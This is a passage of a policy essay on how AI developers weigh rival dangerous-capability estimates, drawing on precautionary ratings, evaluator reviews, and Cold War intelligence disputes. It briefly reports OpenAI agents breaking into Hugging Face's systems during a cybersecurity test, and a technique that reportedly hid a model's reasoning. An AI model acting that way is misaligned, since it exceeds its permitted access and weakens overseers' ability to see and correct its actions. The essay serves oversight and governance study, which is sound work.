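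The researcher's post for METR relies on this difference. It proposes large trials perhaps twice a year, with quicker tests of each model in between. If a trial showed that a hosted model needed stronger safeguards, the company could add them, and the few months of higher risk before that might be tolerable if misuse was unlikely. The author accepts that this reasoning fails when a developer can't take a release back or the stakes between trials are intolerably high. The case for acting on the highest estimate is therefore much stronger for a model with published weights than for a hosted one.

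### What makes an estimate credible

Without some test of credibility, the most alarmed evaluator would decide every case under this rule. At a minimum, someone outside the team that produced the estimate should read the transcripts of the successes and confirm that the model did the task. The team should replace any faulty or leaked tasks and run the test again. The feared attacker must also be able to afford the set-up. A notes file costs nothing, so the outside result in the invented case easily passes this check.

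The developer should use the central value of a credible estimate, not the top of its range. Otherwise, the smallest and worst tests would often produce the most alarming estimates. Six successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to 88%, but one success in two attempts is consistent with a rate of up to nearly 99%.

Anyone who wants to discard a high estimate should have to name a specific fault in it by the agreed deadline. A feeling that the evaluator is alarmist isn't enough, and neither is a lower result from a weaker harness. Sometimes no estimate is credible. METR didn't trust any of its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a developer looking for the highest credible one would have had to turn to other evidence, as METR did.

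### Two precautionary ratings in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, which it called AI Safety Level 3. Its policy at the time required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that the policy also required them when the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below that threshold.

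Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tasks. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. When Anthropic released the model, it was still working out whether these improvements amounted to significant help. It didn't treat Claude Sonnet 4 the same way, because that model had improved more modestly and Anthropic judged that it did not come near the threshold.

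Under the decision, Anthropic filtered what users asked Opus 4 and what it answered, at first only for biological weapons. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic had started preparing after its previous launch, so it didn't have to develop the filters in the last weeks before release. It said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

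OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs code for its users. It rated the agent "High" for biology, which it defined as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this.

The evidence OpenAI did have was mixed. SecureBio, an outside group, found the agent about as good as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on tasks that didn't depend on finding and combining many sources, and better on those that did. On ten very hard questions of the second kind, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts OpenAI invited to try the agent thought inexperienced people would still need practical skill and judgement, and that its mistakes could delay even somewhat experienced users by months.

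OpenAI gave the rating because its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and several small improvements can take a model over it even if none of them looks important alone. This is a good argument against comparing each new model only with the last one and always finding the difference too small to matter.

How useful the High rating is depends on the safeguards that come with it. Along with the rating, OpenAI had the agent refuse prompts that might be meant to help someone make a biological weapon, and set up systems to flag risky requests for expert review. Fortune (2025) quotes Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, who said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. An online review, also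 titled *ChatGPT Agent*, criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it had the security controls that a High rating requires.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a lower outside estimate

In February 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex its first High rating for cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence that the model qualified. To qualify, a model must be able to remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one of OpenAI's three sets of tests. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, which OpenAI called "necessary but not sufficient" for the rating.

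Most of the improvement came from the practice networks, where the model solved 12 of 15 scenarios, up from eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. By that rule, a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would solve a scenario 56% of the time. The networks also had no active defenders, so OpenAI had no direct evidence about the targets its threshold describes.

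Irregular's results were less alarming. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, and Irregular judged the model "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, neither of which had a High rating. GPT-5.2 equalled or beat GPT-5.3-Codex on three sets of narrower tasks. Irregular had run the older models in a different harness, which may explain part of these results. Irregular described the High rating as "a conservative deployment posture" and did not object to it.

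Here the developer, OpenAI, had the higher estimate and acted on it. The outside result doesn't refute that estimate, since the two companies ran different tests. But OpenAI's description of its tests supports at most the conclusion that it "cannot rule out" the higher estimate.

Readers can easily miss that qualification. On the day of the release, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. It also reported a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the model the first that "hits" High. People who saw only Altman's post would have thought OpenAI had found that the model reached High, when it had applied that rating as a precaution.

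The safeguards were fairly mild. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. OpenAI expected this to affect very little traffic. Customers who often do advanced security work have to verify their identity.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity is much higher. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

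On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. It had not finished those tests, and outside testing was still to come. Even so, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all agentic use of the model for risky actions.

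The burden of the precautionary judgement of August 7 is hard to separate from the effects of an incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Only some of this was due to the August 7 judgement, but that judgement was clearly more burdensome than the filters of 2025.

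By September 1 OpenAI had better evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have leaked into Astra's training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI then declared that Astra met the Critical threshold.

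This is close to how the rule ought to work. OpenAI acted on a provisional high estimate, checked whether leaked answers could explain it, and then replaced it with a firmer one. Waiting for the firmer estimate would have left Astra under weaker controls for 25 more days. The public evidence is still incomplete, since the definition refers to "many" protected systems and OpenAI described attacks on a browser and an operating system. The announcement also named no outside evaluator who had reached the same judgement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* supports the view that capability rose. Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest-style challenges built on real systems, against 34 for Sol, although a large increase doesn't by itself show that a model has crossed a threshold.

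OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and released Astra in September despite the Critical rating. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

### The trial of 153 novices

The best evidence on the biology ratings arrived months after the decisions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on tasks that mimic part of what a biological attacker would have to do.

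Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This result doesn't show that AI was useless, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the unaided success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Combining results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, calls this a positive trend.

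Anthropic and OpenAI had said they could not rule out significant help to novices, and a trial this small can't either. The trial also covers only some of what their thresholds describe. METR's post adds that participants may not have made full use of the models, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image. But the trial gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory, which a lone novice would probably lack.

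The result does count against the higher estimates of the time. It surprised most specialists and expert forecasters, and several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. Computer-based tests had much higher results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). A developer that used the highest estimate from such tests to forecast success in a laboratory would probably have expected far too much.

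I think the decisions of 2025 still look reasonable. The trial came out nine months after Claude Opus 4, cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models appeared while it was running. A company couldn't have waited for it, and narrow filters were a modest burden given the uncertainty. Leaving such a rating in place without review is harder to justify. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same biology rating a few weeks after ChatGPT agent, still without definitive evidence, and was applying it to GPT-5.3-Codex the following February. Later models are more capable, so the rating may well be right for them, but it needs to be justified separately for each one.

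### The bomber gap

Acting on a high estimate has a much greater downside when the precaution is expensive and hard to reverse. In the mid-1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have more long-range bombers than the United States. Much of the alarm came from an air show near Moscow in July 1955, where American observers counted 28 new Bison jet bombers. According to the usual account, there were only 18, and the first ten flew out of sight, turned round and came past again with eight others.

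Air Force analysts took the count as a sign of mass production and assumed Soviet factories would build bombers at a high rate. In 1956 US intelligence forecast about 800 Soviet heavy bombers by around 1960. The Air Force wanted more B-52 bombers, and a large Soviet fleet was the best argument for them. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, warned a Senate inquiry that the Soviet fleet would overtake his within a few years. Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested.

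In July 1956 the U-2 made its first flights over the Soviet Union. It photographed nine bomber bases where the Air Force expected to find Bison bombers, but the photographs showed no Bisons. Forecasts of the Soviet bomber force fell over the next few years, and the Soviets ended up with fewer than 200 heavy bombers. The government kept the photographs secret, so the public argument over a "bomber gap" continued after the evidence for it had collapsed.

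The high estimate of Soviet bomber numbers would have passed a casual check in 1955, because trained observers had seen the aircraft and nobody could prove that the factories weren't busy. It would have done worse in a check that required evidence others could reproduce, because it depended heavily on one display that the Soviets had staged. The U-2 programme cost a small fraction of the extra $900 million. When a precaution is that expensive, a high estimate is a better reason to pay for evidence quickly than to pay for the precaution. A content filter is much cheaper than a fleet of bombers, and a company can switch it off, but holding back a large training run is more like building the bombers.

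### The incentive to test less

If a developer must act on the highest credible estimate, adding an evaluator can raise that estimate but never lower it. Suppose a model is safely below a threshold, and each evaluator has an independent 10% chance of wrongly placing it above. The chance of a false alarm is 10% with one evaluator and 41% with five. A company that wants to avoid needless safeguards therefore has an incentive to hire only one evaluator, give it little time and not ask for a better harness.

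Reading transcripts and rerunning tests can reduce this problem. If these checks expose four out of five false alarms, each evaluator's chance of causing one falls to 2%, and the chance that at least one of five evaluators causes one falls to about 10%.

The starting assumption matters more. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, weak testing would have left the stronger protections in place. OpenAI's three cybersecurity tests created the opposite incentive. Earlier models had not been rated High after falling short on at least one test, and a poor harness could also make a model fall short. OpenAI's leaders also considered other evidence, which limits the danger.

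A developer could also commit before testing to a set number of evaluators and a minimum budget for each, and treat the capability as not ruled out if it fails to meet either commitment. It would then gain nothing by cutting the tests short. OpenAI hired Irregular to test both GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, so the rule has not stopped it from seeking outside estimates altogether, but outsiders cannot count the tests that a company decided not to commission.

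## The case for putting rival estimates before the decision-maker

A developer that pools its estimates or acts on the highest one gives its chief executive a single figure. Some people think she most needs to know how far informed people differ and why, which a single figure hides. An average of 28% might come from three evaluators who all said 28%, or from three who said 5%, 20% and 60%. In the second case, somebody probably knows something the others don't or has made a mistake, but an executive who sees only the average has no reason to ask about it.

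US intelligence agencies have put rival estimates before decision-makers for decades by recording dissents in National Intelligence Estimates. In AI, hardly anyone defends this practice as a general rule, and readers mostly have to infer support for it from what people ask developers to report.

In the invented case, suppose both teams now accept that the missing notes file explains the developer's ten failures, but they still disagree about real attacks. The executive could receive something like this:

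| | Developer's team | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate against real companies | 10% | 60% |
| Main reason | Real networks have staff watching for intruders | Most companies notice intruders too late |
| What would change the estimate | Several successes against defended practice networks | No successes against defended practice networks |
| Preferred decision | Release with filters | Vetted security firms only |

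From the table, the decision-maker can see that the teams now agree about the model's skill at hacking but disagree about human defenders, and that the same test could change either team's mind. She could not learn any of this from an average of 35%. She might release the model to vetted firms while the teams run the test.

President Obama faced a real choice of this kind in spring 2011. CIA officers thought that Osama bin Laden might be living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but nobody had clearly seen his face. According to later accounts, the officer leading the search was about 95% sure, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%, and some analysts who reviewed the case independently went as low as 40%. Morell told Obama that they all had the same information, but that officers who had spent recent years catching terrorists were more confident than those who had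 lived through the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

That explanation was probably more useful than any of the percentages. Obama called the odds fifty-fifty and ordered a raid, which suited the uncertainty better than an air strike because troops could find out who was in the house. Bin Laden was there, but one success isn't enough to tell whether 40% or 95% was the better estimate.

### Forms of organised disagreement

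Organisations have several ways of getting disagreement in front of a leader, and people often confuse them.

A recorded dissent is a written statement, placed beside the official view, in which someone who really disagrees gives their reasons. The Army's footnote to the August 1960 missile estimate was one example. In the invented case, a member of the developer's own staff might write that the ten failures showed only that the harness was poor. A recorded dissent takes almost no effort, but it requires someone who already disagrees and is willing to say so.

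A devil's advocate objects because a manager has assigned the job, and may privately agree with everyone else. Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit after it failed to foresee the attack of October 1973. Colleagues know the advocate is playing a part, which is the method's obvious weakness. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups produced more and better solutions when one member sincerely disagreed than when the experimenters had told a member to argue the other side.

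A red team imitates an opponent. In a 2002 American war game, the retired general Paul Van Riper played the enemy and sank 16 US warships early on. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. AI companies use "red teaming" more narrowly, usually for attacks on a model or its safeguards. An AI red team can find that an attack works, but someone else has to judge how likely real attackers are to manage it.

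In competitive analysis, separate teams produce rival estimates from the same evidence. It is the most expensive of these methods, but it can show how much of an estimate comes from judgement. If two teams read the same transcripts and one puts the probability of danger at 10% and the other at 50%, more transcripts of the same kind may not resolve the disagreement. The best-known attempt, in 1976, went badly enough that people still cite it as a warning.

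### The Team B exercise

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a professor at the University of Chicago, accused the CIA of systematically underestimating how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. Around 1960, US intelligence agencies had overestimated the number. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders, asked the CIA's director, William Colby, to let independent experts prepare a rival assessment. Colby refused because he doubted that an ad hoc group could be more thorough than the whole intelligence community. President Ford removed him in November 1975, and the new director, George H. W. Bush, approved the rival assessment in May 1976, against the advice of his top analysts.

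The exercise divided 16 outside experts into three panels. One studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, one the accuracy of Soviet intercontinental missiles, and one the Soviet Union's strategic policy and objectives. The official analysts were Team A and the outside experts Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired the panel on objectives. His panel drew most of the attention, and "Team B" now usually refers to it alone.

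The panels worked from the highly classified data that the agencies used for their annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The US Navy refused to give its data on anti-submarine warfare to either Team B or the CIA. Besides reinterpreting the data, Pipes's panel reviewed past estimates and attacked the way the agencies had produced them.

Pipes's panel mainly accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. American officials believed that neither side could win a nuclear war, so each would deter the other. The panel concluded that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win one. It saw Soviet civil defence, missile programmes and bombers as preparation for such a war, while the agencies had seen them mostly as a response to a history of invasion.

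The agencies had no good evidence that the Soviets had deployed a new way of finding submarines without listening for them. Pipes's panel found this lack of evidence hard to explain, given how much research the Soviets were doing, and suggested that they might already have deployed such a system. Anyone who reasons this way can treat a failed search for a system as evidence that it exists.

Later evidence on the panel's claims is mixed, though mostly unfavourable:

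| Team B's claim | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| The Soviets would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | They had 235 |
| The economy limited Soviet arms spending much less than it would in the West | In 1983 the CIA concluded that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed markedly since 1976 |
| The Soviets might already be using non-acoustic submarine detection | Some Soviet submarines did carry sensors for detecting wakes, but no public evidence suggests that these put American missile submarines in serious danger |
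| Soviet strategy aimed at winning a nuclear war | Military plans were offensive, but after the Cold War former Soviet officials described leaders who feared nuclear war and wanted to avoid it |

The panel on missile accuracy also seems to have leaned towards the more alarming reading. In 1985, newspapers reported that the CIA had lowered its accuracy estimate for the SS-19, one of the main Soviet missiles.

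The official estimate of December 1976 was gloomier than earlier ones, but people disagree about how much Team B contributed to that. Bush wrote in a covering letter that Team B had had some effect, but that estimates had been growing starker anyway as evidence of Soviet programmes accumulated. Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, thinks Team B influenced the estimate strongly. Derek Leebaert, a historian sympathetic to the panel, writes that the CIA conceded all the essential points about Soviet nuclear strategy. The estimate also included an ordinary dissent in the other direction from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which didn't believe Soviet leaders saw winning a nuclear war as a practical goal.

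Anne Hessing Cahn, who later worked at the US arms control agency, checked the panel's specific claims about weapons and called them all wrong. Raymond Garthoff of the Brookings Institution was almost as harsh, adding that the panel's mistaken "corrections" always made the threat look larger. Pipes replied in 2003 that his panel had addressed only one question, whether Soviet nuclear strategy differed from American strategy, and that events had proved it right. Leebaert accepts that the panel made mistakes but says that Russian sources support it on the key issues.

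Richard Betts of Columbia University explains why both camps can claim to have won. In 1976 almost everyone agreed that the Soviet military planned to take the offensive if war came. The dispute was about whether Soviet leaders wanted or expected a war, and on that question the evidence of caution was much stronger. In Betts's view, Pipes compared what American politicians intended with what Soviet generals planned. The two teams had shared their evidence but were partly answering different questions.

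The choice of members did more damage. Paul Warnke, an arms control official, complained that everyone on Pipes's panel had made a career of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm. They were chosen deliberately, since Bush's letter described the experiment as a test of whether people known for more sombre views could change the official judgement. No team of optimists was invited. A president who read both documents would have seen the official view and an alarming one, and might easily have placed the truth between them, when on many points it was less alarming than either.

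Somebody leaked the results to the press shortly after Jimmy Carter won the 1976 election, and opponents of détente used them to argue for a large arms build-up. Bush himself came to think the approach was easy to manipulate for purposes other than accuracy.

The idea still has defenders. Rovner argues that outside scrutiny can force analysts to be frank about their assumptions, and that the exercise became hostile when the panel turned from assessing the Soviet Union to criticizing the agencies. An AI developer could avoid the worst of this by asking both teams a narrow question, such as how many of 40 specified networks the model would break into with a budget of $10,000 each. Asking "Is this model dangerous?" would cause the same confusion as asking about Soviet objectives did. The developer should also let someone without a stake in the release choose the teams' members, and include both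 people who expect the danger to be small and people who expect it to be large.

### STREAM and the disclosure of disagreement

Even without a competing team, a developer can report where its own reviewers disagreed. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a reporting standard that includes this, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers reports on benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, but they think it would be fairly easy to extend to cyberattacks or AI research.

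STREAM is a checklist of questions about a developer's report. Most of them concern the test itself, such as which version of the model the developer tested and whether safeguards were active. The last group concerns interpretation. A developer should say what it concluded, what results would have proved that conclusion wrong, how it expects near-term models to perform, and how long reviewers had to interpret the results before deployment. It should also describe any notable disagreement over what the results meant and how it handled that disagreement. The standard illustrates a good answer with an invented three-person review panel, so this isn't an example of a real developer disclosing a disagreement.

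The question about time matters for dissent because, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, in-house teams and outside evaluators often work under intense commercial pressure. A reviewer who gets the results two days before a launch may have doubts but no time to turn them into an argument.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because a dissent about biological weapons may contain details that would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave such details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. The public would at least learn that a disagreement existed and that someone outside the company had examined it.

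STREAM measures the quality of reporting, so a developer could describe a disagreement fully and still have run a poor test. If a report mentions no disagreement, readers can't easily tell whether the reviewers agreed or were never asked. Developers would give readers more information by publishing the number of reviewers and the estimate each one gave before discussing it with the others.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

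Anthropic has published something close to this for automated research. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, included a survey of 18 staff who had used the model. None thought it had crossed the company's threshold, which at the time was the ability to do the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Two described it, with caveats, as close to a replacement for one. The company therefore disclosed a fairly mild minority view.

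The next survey, for Claude Opus 4.6, produced a sharper split. Anthropic asked 16 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and harness. Five initially chose an answer above "unlikely", the lowest option, which was defined as a chance below 50%.

Anthropic then messaged those five directly. It reported in the system card that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It wrote in its February 2026 risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly answered the question in the follow-up. Anthropic had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different".

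In its original review, METR (2026) called it a significant issue that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and that one didn't directly answer. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording, but still described it in an appendix.

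The way Anthropic looked for mistakes matters more than the missing answer. If a fifth of the staff had misread the question, whichever answer they gave, about two of the 11 who said "unlikely" would have been among them. Nobody would have found out, because Anthropic followed up only with the people who gave alarming answers. METR also warned that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pushed these five hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

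The survey would have been hard to interpret even if nobody had followed up. All 16 people could have thought there was a 40% chance the model met the threshold, and Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed it did. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write any percentage. Anthropic also told respondents on the form that the survey was one of its main inputs on "ruling out" the next safety level, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording might nudge people towards the answer Anthropic wanted.

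These problems would take little work to fix. Anthropic could ask all 16 people the clarified question, have someone outside the team contact them, and publish both rounds of answers. This is worth doing because most of the company's autonomy tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on these answers. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was dismayed that the company had gone ahead based on a staff survey, but he agreed with the decision to release the model and thought that other companies' procedures were worse.

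### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

Anthropic also publishes outside criticism. It released its first pilot report on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work, which covered models deployed as of summer 2025, with an internal review and an independent review by METR. For the later report on automated research, METR saw an internal review but listed it among the non-public evidence.

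In its review of that later report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it said it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely only on the evidence in the original report. METR was reassured by its own tests and by months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

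An executive who heard only that METR agreed would miss that there were no months of public use to rely on at release, and that there won't be any for the next model either. If that model is more capable and the company supports its conclusion with a similar survey, METR's agreement about Opus 4.6 gives little reason to trust that conclusion.

METR's criticism also came too late to inform the decision to release Opus 4.6, though it could improve the next risk report. Anthropic released the model in early February. METR began its official review on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, and published in May. For the approach to work as its supporters intend, reviewers need the evidence before the release decision, even if the public reads their conclusions afterwards.

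### What dissent may cost

An executive will see a dissent only if someone is willing to write it. Suppose three reviewers think the official estimate is too low. If each has a 90% chance of speaking up, the executive will almost certainly hear from at least one. If fear for their jobs cuts that chance to 30%, she will hear from none of them about a third of the time (0.7³) and may take the silence for agreement.

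At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Their dispute with the company concerned contact with outside evaluators and the freedom to object, not a capability estimate. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account.

The company had been looking for the source of a news story about a technique in GPT-6 Astra that reportedly made the model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. According to Balesni, investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company, as the suspected leaker, and asked to see the three researchers' messages with him. Some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal. Greenblatt denies leaking anything, and all three say they never shared confidential information with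 anyone outside OpenAI.

OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for violating clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company refers to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, but doesn't explain what it was. It says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, forgives mistakes made in good faith, and is completing contracts with outside safety assessors.

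The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, which he says was his job. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it first. The proposal asked companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't read.

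Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Confidentiality rules are legitimate, and a company may have good reasons not to publish details of an employee's misconduct. There is also some evidence that OpenAI had tolerated open criticism. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes a September post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. But OpenAI dismissed three prominent internal critics at once and gave the public no specific account of what they had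 done.

Their colleagues can become more careful without knowing the truth. Korbak says former co-workers have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he is in a dispute with the company, but the reaction is plausible. Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, argues that OpenAI would say it supports open discussion whether or not it did, so employees will judge it by what it does. He thinks an important early test is whether it grants the request in the researchers' letter, one of several, for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

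Government offers some examples of how to protect dissent. A dissenting footnote in a National Intelligence Estimate appears in an agency's name, so no analyst has to stand behind it alone. The US State Department has had a Dissent Channel since 1971, through which diplomats can send objections to senior officials. The department must reply, and its rules forbid reprisals. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff at AI developers when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers with the power to act. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It doesn't clearly protect someone who tells an outside evaluator that the company's capability estimate is too low.

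Anonymous estimates would help with routine disagreements. Anthropic's survey can't have been anonymous to the people running it, because they knew whom to contact afterwards. An outside evaluator could hold the names instead, ask any follow-up questions, and give the executive only the answers and reasons. In a group of 16, colleagues might still guess who wrote what, so a rule against reprisals would also be necessary.

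### Choosing the convenient estimate

Critics say that a chief executive with a launch date, if shown estimates of 5%, 20% and 60%, will choose the 5% and feel that an expert has approved the release. Team B's history supports this worry, since people who already wanted an arms build-up found an estimate that supported their view.

Presenting a single figure doesn't remove the temptation, however, because whoever chooses it may pick the convenient one before the executive sees anything. The missile estimate of August 1960 put the CIA director's choice first but also included the rival forecasts, so later readers could see what he had rejected and whose forecast had come closest.

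Executives can also limit their own freedom to pick a convenient estimate. Before seeing any estimates, the chief executive could write down what she will do at each level of probability, for example that above 10% she will restrict the model to vetted customers. She would then have to explain in writing why she rejected the less convenient estimates, and the people who made them could reply directly to the board. If a missed danger would do far more harm than needless safeguards, even the 5% estimate justifies the safeguards, so choosing it would not let her avoid them. She could still choose a convenient figure for the harm from a missed danger, so she should write that down in advance too.

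A developer that dislikes a high estimate could also manufacture disagreement by hiring another evaluator who is likely to produce a low one, then presenting the question as open. McCaslin and colleagues mention that tobacco companies funded sympathetic scientists for decades to support false claims about safety. The executive and the board should therefore see every estimate the company commissioned, including unfinished ones, and be told who chose each evaluator.

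Too many dissents can be as unhelpful as none. The August 1960 estimate carried so many footnotes that a busy reader could hardly have known which ones mattered. It would be better to give the executive only the disagreements that could change her decision, and leave the rest in an appendix. But whoever sorts them has some influence over that decision, so each dissenter should be able to insist on putting one objection on the first page.

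These rules don't prevent a determined executive from reading a good dissent, writing a weak reply and releasing the model anyway. The board could overrule her, but it is responsible for the same company and may also want the release.

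## The case for leaving the judgement to an outside body

Everyone who can settle a capability dispute inside a company, from the safety reviewer to the board, depends on that company's success. Some people therefore think that someone with no stake in the release, rather than the developer, should decide which estimate of the model is right. Drug approval already works roughly like this. The company runs the trials, and a regulator judges whether they show that the drug is safe enough to sell.

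The argument holds even if everyone is honest. Suppose missing a danger would be three times as bad as adding needless safeguards, so that safeguards are worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 25%. If the developer would pay for all the safeguards but suffer only a tenth of the harm from a missed danger, its break-even probability is 1/(1 + 0.3), or about 77%. The developer could fully accept an outside estimate of 60% and still expect to gain by leaving the safeguards out.

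Hardly anyone in AI thinks the judgement should be left entirely to an outside body. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but they didn't promise to let them decide anything. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, welcomed the promises. But its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such work "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

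### Testing, publishing and blocking

Independent oversight includes three separate powers: testing a model, publishing the results, and blocking its release. In the invented case, the outside evaluator could test the model because the developer gave it access. The power to publish would have let it announce its six successes even if the developer objected, and the power to block would have let it stop the release until the developer explained the difference or added safeguards.

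| | Test | Publish | Block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired evaluators | If the developer invites them | Usually need consent to use confidential information | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Within limits agreed with the developer | After the developer redacts confidential information | No |
| UK and US institutes | By voluntary agreement | Some results, subject to confidentiality | No |
| EU AI Office | Can demand access by law | Subject to confidentiality | Can order a model restricted or withdrawn, but doesn't approve it in advance |

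The British and American institutes can do a lot of testing without any power to demand it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes and with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular). It had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final candidates. But the developer controls the timetable. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the UK institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator could hardly trace a disagreement between estimates to its cause in that time.

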